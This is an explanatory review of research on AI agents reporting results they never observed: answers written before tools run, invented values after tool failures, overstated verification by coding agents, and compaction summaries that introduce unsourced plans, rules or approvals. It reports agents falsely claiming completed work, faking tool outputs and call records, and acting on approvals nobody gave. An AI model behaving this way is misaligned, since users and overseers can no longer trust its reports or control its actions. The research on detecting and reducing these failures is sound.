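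In July, Anthropic changed the notices about background tasks to state explicitly that no human has provided any input, to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". The note does not identify the source of these approvals, but the wording fits a model writing them itself better than it fits a labelling error. These entries are the closest thing to an official explanation, and none of them mentions Dwyer's cases. Anthropic's April post-mortem on the quality of Claude Code describes another fault, in which the software kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning, and links it to forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

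On balance, a user turn written by the model is the better explanation for the messages that begin with "Human:". Dwyer's examples are less clear. The model almost certainly wrote the words, since no other part of the software would have composed a chatty reply about flights, but the software could still have filed them under the wrong role afterwards. Dwyer later added that readers had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces, including ChatGPT's, often as a conversation neared the context window limit, which makes a single bug in Claude Code less likely to be the cause of all the reports. The raw record of a session would settle an individual case, because it shows whether the approval was in a block marked as the user's or in the assistant's own turn.

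## How agents report results they never observed

The approvals that Claude Code acted on were probably text that the model had written in place of a user's message. A model can also write text in place of a tool's result. In other cases, the tool runs but fails, or it checks less than the agent later claims. Sometimes an agent records an event just because it was due, as with the shop agent's 60 cans. The resulting log entries can look identical, but they arise in different ways, and some have little in common with a person's doubt about the front door.

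### An answer written before the tool runs

In a common agent design called ReAct, the model writes its tool calls as ordinary text. It writes a line beginning "Action:", and the software runs the tool and adds the result. Once the model has enough information, it writes a line beginning "Final Answer:". The model can keep writing without waiting for the result, so the software has to cut it off after the action, usually with a stop sequence, a string that ends the model's output as soon as it appears.

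In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 13 models in a loop with no stop sequence and with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. The parser, the code that reads the model's text and decides what to do next, looked for a final answer first. If a model wrote an action and a final answer in the same piece of text, the parser accepted the answer and ended the run without calling the tool.

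The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs with no tool call, and in 462 of them the model wrote the action and the final answer together. For example, a model asked about the weather in London might write a request for the forecast and, two lines later, report 14 degrees and light rain. That report would be the model's guess at what the tool would return.

Some of these answers contained only a placeholder, or said what the agent was going to do. Gurram's counts for the nine models add up to 272 of the 469 runs (58%) in which a language model acting as judge found an invented result. Gurram also applied a fixed rule to all the runs of all 13 models. By that rule, the share of runs with an invented result ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Hermes 3, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. The rule missed about a third of the cases the judge flagged,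 so the true rates are probably higher, though nobody has yet checked the judge's labels against human ones.

The interface had a large effect. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this loop, but in 93.5% with native function calling, in which the model sends its request in a separate structured form instead of as a line of text. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of a model in a particular loop. The comparison covers only one model, but it shows that a developer could remove some of these errors without changing the model.

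Simulating the tools doesn't seem to be why the models made up results. In a small pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as a web search and a calculator. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones.

These answers are hard to recognise from their text alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of the ordinary tasks that Gurram could check. Simple text matching still passed 63.4% of its answers because they named the right city or event, but only 5.6% passed when checked against what the tools would have returned.

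In this case, the model writes an answer that includes a temperature before any tool has returned one. Calling this a failure of reality monitoring would be a stretch, but it starts to resemble one if the software saves the answer, because whoever reads it next finds a temperature and has no way to tell that no tool returned it.

The error still occurs, although all 13 models are more than a year old and most current products use structured calls. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on errands in simulated apps, such as email and shopping. When asked to return an Amazon order, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote what looked like tool outputs and return numbers in its own reply, then reported that the return had gone through. Its real calls had produced only authentication and API errors.

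### A value the tool never returned

An agent can also call the tool properly and get nothing usable back. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built a benchmark of 1,024 questions to test this situation. Each question asks for an exact value from a fictional company's systems, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, so the answer can't come from the model's training. The software forces the model to call a tool, and every call, including retries, returns the same useless result.

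Sethi and colleagues count a response as honest if it says the lookup failed. They count it as dishonest if it states a value that the result can't support or gives a false reason for declining, such as having no access to account balances. Their term "dishonest" describes the response and implies nothing about intent. Their main analysis uses the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer.

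The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Overall, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest, but the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's result made the failure explicit.

| What the tool returned | Status field | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redaction mark instead of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | ok | 23.3% |
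| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field in question | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The fabrication rates count both invented values, such as "The current balance is $4,182.30", and responses that pass on the redaction mark or the corrupted text as if it were the balance. The top figure of 45.3% is therefore not the share of responses with an invented number. A user would probably notice a redaction mark or corrupted text, but only one of the study's 5,111 responses gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

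The prompt made some difference. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, 10.2% of responses were dishonest. Three other models also fabricated more answers when the prompt included that instruction. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, 24.7% of responses were dishonest, though the procedure was slightly different. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. The study's validation is its weakest part, because a model from the same family as the main one labelled the responses and one person checked only 30 of them.

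An agent can also make this error by reading missing data as zero. Suppose the shop agent's stock tool returned "ok" and an empty field, and the agent wrote "0 cans in storage". The note would look exactly like a count, and this time the agent would have called the stock tool before writing it.

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files after Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, seems to have made an error of this type. He had asked the agent to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed. Its later commands renamed and overwrote the files instead of moving them. Listing the directory before moving anything would have shown whether the new folder was there.

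### A partial check taken as proof

Coding agents usually run some kind of check, and it often succeeds, but they report more than the check showed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected cases from real conversations in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the agent's records and classified 339 claims.

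| What was wrong with the claim | Share of 339 claims |
|---|---|
| It overstated what the work had achieved | 69.3% |
| It misreported a number, an action or the result of a check | 13.3% |
| It gave an unproven cause or an incorrect technical rule | 12.4% |
| It assigned real work or evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% |

Some claims belong to more than one row. The first row includes 56 claims (16.5% of the total) in which the agent took an intermediate result as proof of a further outcome. In one, a database was missing tables, so the agent added calls to a routine that sets them up and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine had been discarding every instruction it received, as each one began with a comment. In another case, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a mock client, which stands in for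 the real program. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

People make a similar inference when they hear that a safe-cracker put a match to a fuse and later recall that he lit it. The agent's inference is harder to spot because the agent did edit the code and the test did pass. Someone who checks the log for invention will find a successful command where the report says there was one, and then has to ask what that command could have shown.

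The claims in the last row come closest to source misattribution in people. One agent sent out a fix to a website and then reported that the site was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it came from the previous version, and the agent attributed it to the new one, which had not yet started.

An experiment by Gurram suggests that agents do this quite easily. The software let the model write a correct tool call, then secretly changed one detail before running it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. The model received the result for the wrong city and could notice the error only by reading the result carefully. Seven models gave 516 correct answers without the change, and 286 of these (55%) became wrong with it. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right detail. Ordinary tools don't swap cities, so the experiment is weak evidence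 of how often such errors happen in practice, but it shows that models may accept a result without checking what it is about.

Claims that a user challenged and an agent conceded over-represent errors that users can notice. Agents also sometimes concede too readily, so Yang and colleagues checked the records and left 56 disputed claims unclassified. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, they annotated 435 work reports from a separate random sample of coding sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57.

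That figure depends on how much inference one allows. In one report, an agent said that an installation command had generated a file. The file had not been there before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file, but the agent never checked. The annotators accepted the claim, but the researchers' automated detector flagged it. The shop agent's "60 cans in storage" is the same general type of inference, but from much weaker evidence, because suppliers miss deliveries far more often than installation commands fail to write their files.

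When users challenged these claims, correcting them took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

### An expected event recorded as done

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models in a setting much like the shop agent's. Each model ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The agent ordered goods by email and received another email when they arrived a few days later. It could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of its history, and it had a memory store for anything older.

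Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, ending with $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, it wrongly concluded that its orders had arrived. It told the subagent that handled physical work to stock the machine, which failed because the goods weren't there. Claude also misread the rules to mean that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then emailed a notice that it was closing down.

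Sending that notice did not close the business, and the simulation kept charging the fee. The agent had mistaken its attempt to close the business for an actual closure, and it interpreted everything that followed on that assumption. It treated the charges as unexplained and tried to contact the FBI.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when a run went wrong and when the agent's context window filled up, so forgetting is not an obvious explanation. With only five runs per model, they could have missed a weak relationship.

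Within weeks, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, were trying the idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shopkeeper, which they called Claudius, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Willison in *Project Vend*, its tools included web search, notes and a way to talk to customers on Slack. Anthropic has since said that the shop lost money over time.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a business deal with "Sarah," a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to change suppliers, and The Decoder reports that it later claimed to have signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that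 its belief in being human was an April Fool's joke. Afterwards Claudius went back to normal.

Nobody had scheduled a meeting, so Claudius wasn't recording a planned event too early. The note gave a reason for Claudius's strange behaviour, and the date may have suggested that reason. A false note is also more troublesome than a false message to a customer, because an agent consults its notes later. A reader of that notebook would have found a conversation with named participants and a plausible subject, on the right day.

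Both cases involve old models, and some newer models report their work much more accurately. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 477 versions of everyday tasks, each with an added pressure such as an order from a supposed authority, a damaged file or a limit on searches. A language model then judged whether each agent's reports had misled the user.

| Model | Misleading runs, among those with a clear verdict |
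|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 472 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 405 (1.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 of 466 (12.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 of 414 (15.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 114 of 459 (24.8%) |

The judge reached no clear verdict on about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, so that model's figure is less certain than Claude Opus 5's. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to delete a set of emails. It used up its search allowance without deleting any, then reported that all of them were gone. The tasks averaged only 16 turns, so they don't show whether a current model running a shop for months would still try to restock from a delivery that hadn't arrived.

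### How often current agents overclaim

Claude Opus 5's perfect score does not carry over to longer, duller work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service's security or to check mathematical proofs. Each task's files all fitted into every model's context window. The instructions also asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

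The researchers looked for overclaims, which are reports that an agent did or verified something its own tool records do not show. They compared each report with the tool calls and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in a tool result. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

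| Model | Runs with an unread file | Of these: claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks, so its row is based on 40 runs instead of 100. Every task contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

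These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks laborious to review thoroughly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mostly on Claude Opus models, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. But the instructions did not pressure the agents or hint that they should hide anything. Every model could have said that it had read only some of the files, and models did so in a fifth of the incomplete reports.

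Developers report the problem too. In system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, Anthropic now scores "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviours in coding work. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

A main agent usually sees only its subagent's report, not the tool results behind it, and the report comes back through a tool, as environment output. If a subagent writes "all 40 files reviewed", the main agent has an outside source for the claim and nothing in its own context window to contradict it. The main agent can still ask the subagent about its work. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked its subagent what it had actually done, while the other models mostly gave instructions and did not follow up.

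To test the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran six models through the same tasks another 1,200 times, either requiring or forbidding subagents. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the report concealed the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models concealed gaps more often with subagents than alone, while the GPT models did so close to 100% of the time either way. Because the researchers pooled what the main agent and its subagents had read, the result doesn't show whether the main agent overlooked evidence or never received it.

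In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) classified 6,623 complaints about agents from Reddit posts. Of these, 10.3% were about an agent misreporting what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. People post about problems that annoy them and that they happen to notice, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. In a follow-up survey of 73 users, the kinds of failure rated most serious were also rated hardest to notice.

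### Confusion or misreporting

An agent may claim to have read 40 files when it opened 31 without making an error of reality monitoring. In the file reviews that an agent did alone, the list of files and the tool calls were usually still there for it to consult. The model may instead have written the kind of sentence that normally ends a review and never checked it, or it may have learned in training that reports of complete work score better.

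However, an agent may be confused even when the evidence is still in its context window, because it can fail to use that evidence. In the word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues, models misjudged which words had come from the user even though the conversation should still have been available to them. But the record does show that the agent could have avoided the error, and another reader can often do better with the same material. When Yang and colleagues gave their detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, the reports and the preceding logs, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model found 60% with only a plain request to look for them.

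Training may well encourage these false reports, because a grader that sees only the final report can't tell finished work from a confident description of it, and may prefer that description to an honest account of partial work. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, two agents had to forward an email with a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One told the user that the label was unreadable. The other wrote its own text file, gave it the original name, and said that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

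According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has attributed false claims by o3, one of its earlier models, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In the file reviews, the later GPT-5.6 models still concealed the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Either the training did not carry over to this kind of work, or rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible doesn't teach it to admit that it stopped early. Smyth and colleagues favour an explanation based on rewards but did not test it.

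Some false records are hard to attribute to carelessness. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they expected a scorer to read their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues recount that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Those agents were trying out ways to tamper with the record. A coding agent that writes "all clean" after cutting short the output of a check isn't necessarily doing the same.

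Experiments could distinguish the explanations, because they predict different responses to the same change.

| Change | If the model confuses origins | If it doesn't check | If training rewarded false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark more clearly which text came from a tool | Fewer false reports | Little change | Little change |
| Make the model list its evidence before it reports | The errors reappear in the list | Fewer false reports | Fewer, unless it can invent the evidence too |
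| Reward accurate admissions of failure in training | Little change | Some improvement, if it learns to check | Fewer false reports |

Sethi and colleagues' results are relevant to the second row. They added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. When the model wrote "FAILED", it almost always reported the failure honestly in its answer. It could therefore recognise an unusable result when it had to label one, which counts against the idea that it had mistaken its own guess for the tool's value.

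The researchers conclude that the successful instruction worked mainly because it gave the model an approved alternative to answering, since an instruction to verify the result without one left the rate at 6.5%. That fits the view that models state values because an answer seems required. But the successful instruction also listed the kinds of unusable result and made the model commit before answering, so it may have worked partly by getting the model to examine the result. A fairer test would keep the list and the early commitment and change only whether failure was an acceptable outcome.

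The direction of the errors could also help identify their cause. A careless model should sometimes understate its work, for instance by reporting that it skipped a file it had opened. If nearly all of its mistakes make the work look better, reward is a more natural explanation. This evidence would not be enough on its own, because people also err in one direction without meaning to deceive, like the younger adults who assumed they had responded when they had missed an item.

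It would also help to know what a model had registered when it wrote the false sentence. Zhang and colleagues address part of this by keeping everything in time order, so that a tool's result counts as known only from the next turn. Two of their labels, concealment and evasive wording, require the agent to have already observed the problem. But about 83% of the misleading runs that they could classify were outright false claims, which require only that the record contradict the report. They also trained probes on a model's internal activity, and these separated runs with false claims from the others well. The activity came from a different model reading the transcripts afterwards, so the probes' success shows that the text contains clues but doesn't show what the original agent represented as it wrote.

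The agent's activity and private reasoning would be better evidence of whether it has confused a plan with an event. If a model's reasoning includes "I haven't opened the last nine files" and it then reports a full review, it has not made that mistake. If its reasoning instead lists those nine files among the ones it has read, confusion is more likely. Confusion is more likely still when a summary has replaced the tool calls, because the model can no longer check its list against them.

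## How summaries turn plans and guesses into apparent facts

The model that writes an agent's summary during compaction, called the compressor, is usually the same one that did the work. It reduces a long history of requests, results and guesses to about a page of notes, and the agent continues from those notes.

### What goes into a summary and what is lost

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, set out the process formally. When the context grows past a set length, the software divides it into four parts. P is the fixed prompt, including the task. Mₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, Hₜ is the history since then, and Rₜ is the latest interaction. The compressor, C, reads all four and writes a new summary:

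Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

The agent continues from P, the new summary Mₜ, and Rₜ. The software drops the old summary and Hₜ, including every tool call and result in Hₜ. At the next compaction, the compressor receives Mₜ but not Hₜ, so it can copy, reword or delete an old entry but can't compare it with the evidence behind it.

Suppose the software compacted the shop agent's history on Wednesday and again on Friday. On Wednesday, the compressor could read the email to the supplier and the confirmation that it was sent. If it wrote "60 cans ordered, arriving Thursday", Friday's compressor would have only that line, which wouldn't show whether the supplier had replied.

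Systems differ in whether they keep the user's task word for word, as Min and Chen's experiments do. In OpenCode, the agent software that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues used in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the summary replaces the task too, so a user's request stays in the context only if the compressor repeats it.

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories or documentation of agent systems. The collection leaves out Claude Code, whose prompt Anthropic has not published. Twenty-three of the prompts call for facts about what has happened, and 21 call for decisions, remaining work or both. The prompt for Google's Gemini CLI, for example, calls for "The current plan and the IMMEDIATE next step". A model that has to name the next step in its summary must reason about the task again, so part of the summary is new reasoning.

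OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, prompts its compressor for a "compact, factual summary" with five headings: Decisions, Open TODOs, Constraints/Rules, Pending user asks and Exact identifiers. Its software then checks that all five headings are there, that identifiers such as file paths were kept, and that the task comes first among the pending requests, but not whether the entries are true. If a summary fails these checks, the compressor retries once.

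### An early case in a video game

In 2025, Google described how Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue using a similar system. Every 100 turns the software replaced the model's history with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals.

In the game, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini several times concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. As Breunig recounts in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), Google's team called this "context poisoning". Once a false belief got into the goals list, the model kept pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. Instead of trying to walk out, it sometimes let all its Pokémon faint, which returned it to a Pokémon Center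 and cost it half its money.

The belief about the tea came from knowledge of a different game, not from a plan. It lasted because it appeared in many places in the goals and summaries, so correcting one copy left the others. A second instance of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns to point out mistakes, but it sometimes contributed to the fixations. In another run, the developers told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, which seems to have prevented several of these errors. Google's account gives examples of how the problem can arise but doesn't report how often it did.

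### Entries without a source

To measure the problem, Min and Chen used OpenClaw's prompt on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted each task three times and also wrote the summaries. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. Either environment output or the previous summary could support an entry. Min and Chen labelled the entries with Jev, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, and counted any entry that scored below 0.5 as unsupported.

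| Part of the summary | Share unsupported | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Requests still pending | 86.1% | 1,384 |
| Open tasks | 67.7% | 2,600 |
| Decisions | 21.0% | 4,270 |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% | 4,183 |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% | 14,444 |
| Whole summary | 17.9% | 26,881 |

The high figures at the top are less alarming than they look, because a to-do item describes something that hasn't happened, so no tool can have reported it. The user's task also doesn't count as a source here, because the agent can still read it after compaction. OpenClaw's software puts the task at the top of the pending requests in every summary, and it makes up about half of the entries under that heading.

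Jev is also stricter than the language models that Min and Chen had label 300 decisions and to-dos under a written protocol. It accepted only 64.2% of the entries that those models labelled as supported. Min and Chen therefore describe their percentages as upper bounds, and the true figures may be much lower. Their published rates imply that Jev marked nearly half of the sample as unsupported, while the models found no source for about 18%.

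In another respect, the percentages are too low, because an entry counts as supported if the previous summary contained it, even if that summary had no evidence for it. If "60 cans in storage" were in Wednesday's summary, the same words in Friday's would count as supported. The unsupported share fell from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% from the third onwards, partly because earlier summaries had become sources for later ones.

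Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-dos, however many summaries had come before it. Only 20.5% of these reappeared in the next summary, and Min and Chen conclude that the compressor newly writes most of them each time. But the study matched entries by wording, so some of those counted as new may be old ones rephrased.

In the labelled sample, an agent could follow 90.6% of unsupported entries without failing any of the task's checks, compared with 92.2% of supported entries. An agent that rejected every decision or to-do without a source would therefore discard nine or ten good ones for each bad one.

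### What the failed runs followed

The stronger evidence of harm comes from the 44 runs that failed. Min and Chen set nine aside because the benchmark's own solution to the scenario was faulty. For the other 35, annotators, again language models, traced the failed check back to the action that caused it. In 29 of these runs (83%), that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool results supported four of these entries and contradicted three, and the other 22 had no support.

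| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten constraint | 15 | The user wants to send a friend the movie titles the friend asked for. The summary has a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sends every title. |
| Invented deliverable | 5 | The user wants a refund. The summary adds a to-do to report the transaction, and the agent submits an answer that the task doesn't expect. |
| Contradicted state | 3 | The summary lists $531 for one roommate, which differs from the transactions in the app. |
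| Other | 6 | The summary repeats an earlier choice of the agent's or presents a partial result as complete. |

There were only three contradicted states, which are the clearest cases of a false statement that looks like an observation. In the 15 rewritten constraints, the compressor misread the user's request and recorded its own version as the task. This resembles source misattribution, since the agent treats the compressor's words as the user's. The agent followed the paraphrase even though the original request was still in the context window.

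The figure of 29 out of 35 doesn't prove that the summaries caused the failures. The tracing covered only failed runs, and most actions in successful runs probably follow an entry too, because agents are supposed to work through their to-do lists. The failures also came from only ten scenarios, one of which produced nine of the 15 rewritten constraints. Counting each pattern once per scenario leaves 19 cases, and the agent followed an entry in 15 of them.

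### Deleting entries without a source

Removing the entries and running the tasks again is a better test. In Min and Chen's method, Source-Judged Compaction, the compressor writes its summary as usual. The software then splits the summary into entries and retrieves up to three relevant passages from the tool results for each one. Jev estimates the probability that an entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary, and not just a plan, a decision or an interpretation of the task. The software deletes every entry below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The next compaction builds on the pruned version, so a deleted guess can't serve as a source later.

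Min and Chen tried this with two models on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets and email. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Pruned summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
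| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

Pruning helped in every setting, though the smallest gain was two tasks out of 95. Average success per attempt changed less, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points in three settings and falling by one point on OfficeBench with MiniMax-M3. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the hardest AppWorld tasks benefited most, and the share solved in all three attempts rose from 39.7% to 52.4%. The method costs less than a fifth of a cent per task for Jev.

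In one AppWorld task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as a yes or a no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". The ordinary summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, and with that entry the agent deleted the line and failed in two of three attempts but succeeded in the third. Without the entry, it went back to the user's request and succeeded all three times. The entry therefore made the mistake more likely, but not certain.

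It is less clear that the missing source is what makes an entry harmful. Pruning shortened the summaries by 14% to 27% and made the agent rely more on the user's own words, which might have helped regardless of which to-dos the software deleted. None of the comparison methods removed the same number of entries at random. However, when Min and Chen used the compressor's own model as the judge, it deleted a similar share of entries, but the agent did worse than with ordinary summaries in three of the four settings. The choice of entries therefore seems to matter. The result also suggests that a model isn't a dependable judge of which lines in its own summary have a source. When the researchers repeated the same requests five times, this judge changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

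Pruning sometimes removes a useful line. In one task, it deleted a note saying that a text message should go only to newly registered people. GPT-5.6 Luna worked this out again from the user's request, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three attempts. The method depends on the request remaining in the model's context, and Min and Chen haven't tested it in conversations where the user gives instructions along the way. They also triggered compaction at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench, far below the limits of current models, so that compaction would happen within each task.

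### Results from a process that the system had stopped

A summary can also include a real observation but omit the circumstances that limit what it establishes. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a Claude Code user ran a script to send several queries to an outside service and save the answers in a file. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal. The system then stopped the script for running too long, before it had saved anything. The script's exit code was 143, which indicates a termination request from the system.

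Claude Code's summary nevertheless recorded A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results. A new session, running a different version of the model, started from the summary and treated the two results as confirmed. So did the user, and so did a separate Claude chat when the user mentioned them. The user later opened the output file and found 11 failed queries and no successful ones.

The paper's title says that the tool fabricated these results, but the paper's own account is that they had appeared on the screen. The summary left out the exit code, so it no longer showed whether an answer had been saved or only received. The shop agent could make a similar mistake with the confirmation that its email was sent.

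The account also has a gap. If the system stopped the script before it could save anything, the 11 failures in the file probably came from another run. The failures would then show that the results of A1 and A2 were missing, but not that those results were wrong.

The paper calls the failure reproducible but documents only one instance, from one user's work. It adds three other cases from the same two days that it considers structurally identical, though they fit less well. In one, a database had stopped synchronising twenty days earlier without producing an error, and the model reported that it was working. The model's failure to check is enough to explain the false report, without any summary being involved. The paper usefully describes how a summary can mislead, but it can't show how often this happens. Its explanation is also partly conjecture, because Anthropic hasn't published enough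 detail about how Claude Code writes its summaries.

### Rules and approvals that nobody gave

Summaries often state what the agent may do next. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether these statements are accurate, using synthetic tasks such as merging customer records, publishing a report or changing code. For each task, a ledger specified which actions the agent could take freely, which it could not take and which needed a named person's approval. After compaction, a fresh instance of the model, the successor, continued from the system prompt and the summary, without the user's original request.

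False statements about permission were uncommon. On new instances of the test tasks, two AI readers confirmed an invented requirement or prohibition in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b, both small open models. They confirmed a false approval in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged, and two people who checked a sample confirmed more cases than the AI readers. Three much larger open models had rates of 0.3% to 1.7% for invented requirements or prohibitions and 0% to 0.9% for false approvals.

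Chu also cites OpenAI's reports on summaries that its models wrote during training. In one case, a successor followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. OpenAI also flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

To test whether a false sentence changed the successor's behaviour, Chu restored the environment to the moment of compaction. The successor then ran four times from the original summary and four times from a copy with neutral filler in place of the sentence. As a control, Chu changed a different sentence in another copy. For invented restrictions, Chu counted the runs in which the successor asked for approval.

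| Set of tasks | Original summary | With filler | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 | below 0.001 |
| Held-out tasks, planned test | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 0.58 |
| New instances, planned after that result | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 0.027 |
| New instances, compaction point fixed | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | 0.11 |

The last column gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if the sentence made no difference. On the tasks Chu used to develop the study, removing the restriction had a large effect. The main test, which Chu specified in advance, found no reliable effect. The result in the third row appears stronger, but Chu planned that test after seeing the null result, and leaving out either of two groups of tasks would raise p to 0.096.

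The restrictions had different origins in the two sets, which may explain the difference. In the development tasks, the agent had nearly always invented the rule outright. In the held-out tasks, it had usually asked to publish to the wrong place, been refused and concluded that publishing needed approval. Deleting this conclusion doesn't tell the successor where it may publish, so the successor still has a reason to ask. When Chu replaced the false sentence with the true permission, including the right place, requests in the planned test fell from 126 to 43 of 148. Chu came up with this explanation after seeing the data and hasn't tested it separately.

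False approvals were rarer but potentially more harmful. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary still contained the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none when the sentence about the approval was replaced with filler.

Across two sets of replays, replacing false approvals reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Changing other sentences instead resulted in 25. Successors that received the full history took no unauthorized actions. Chu pooled the two sets only afterwards, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four kinds of task. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

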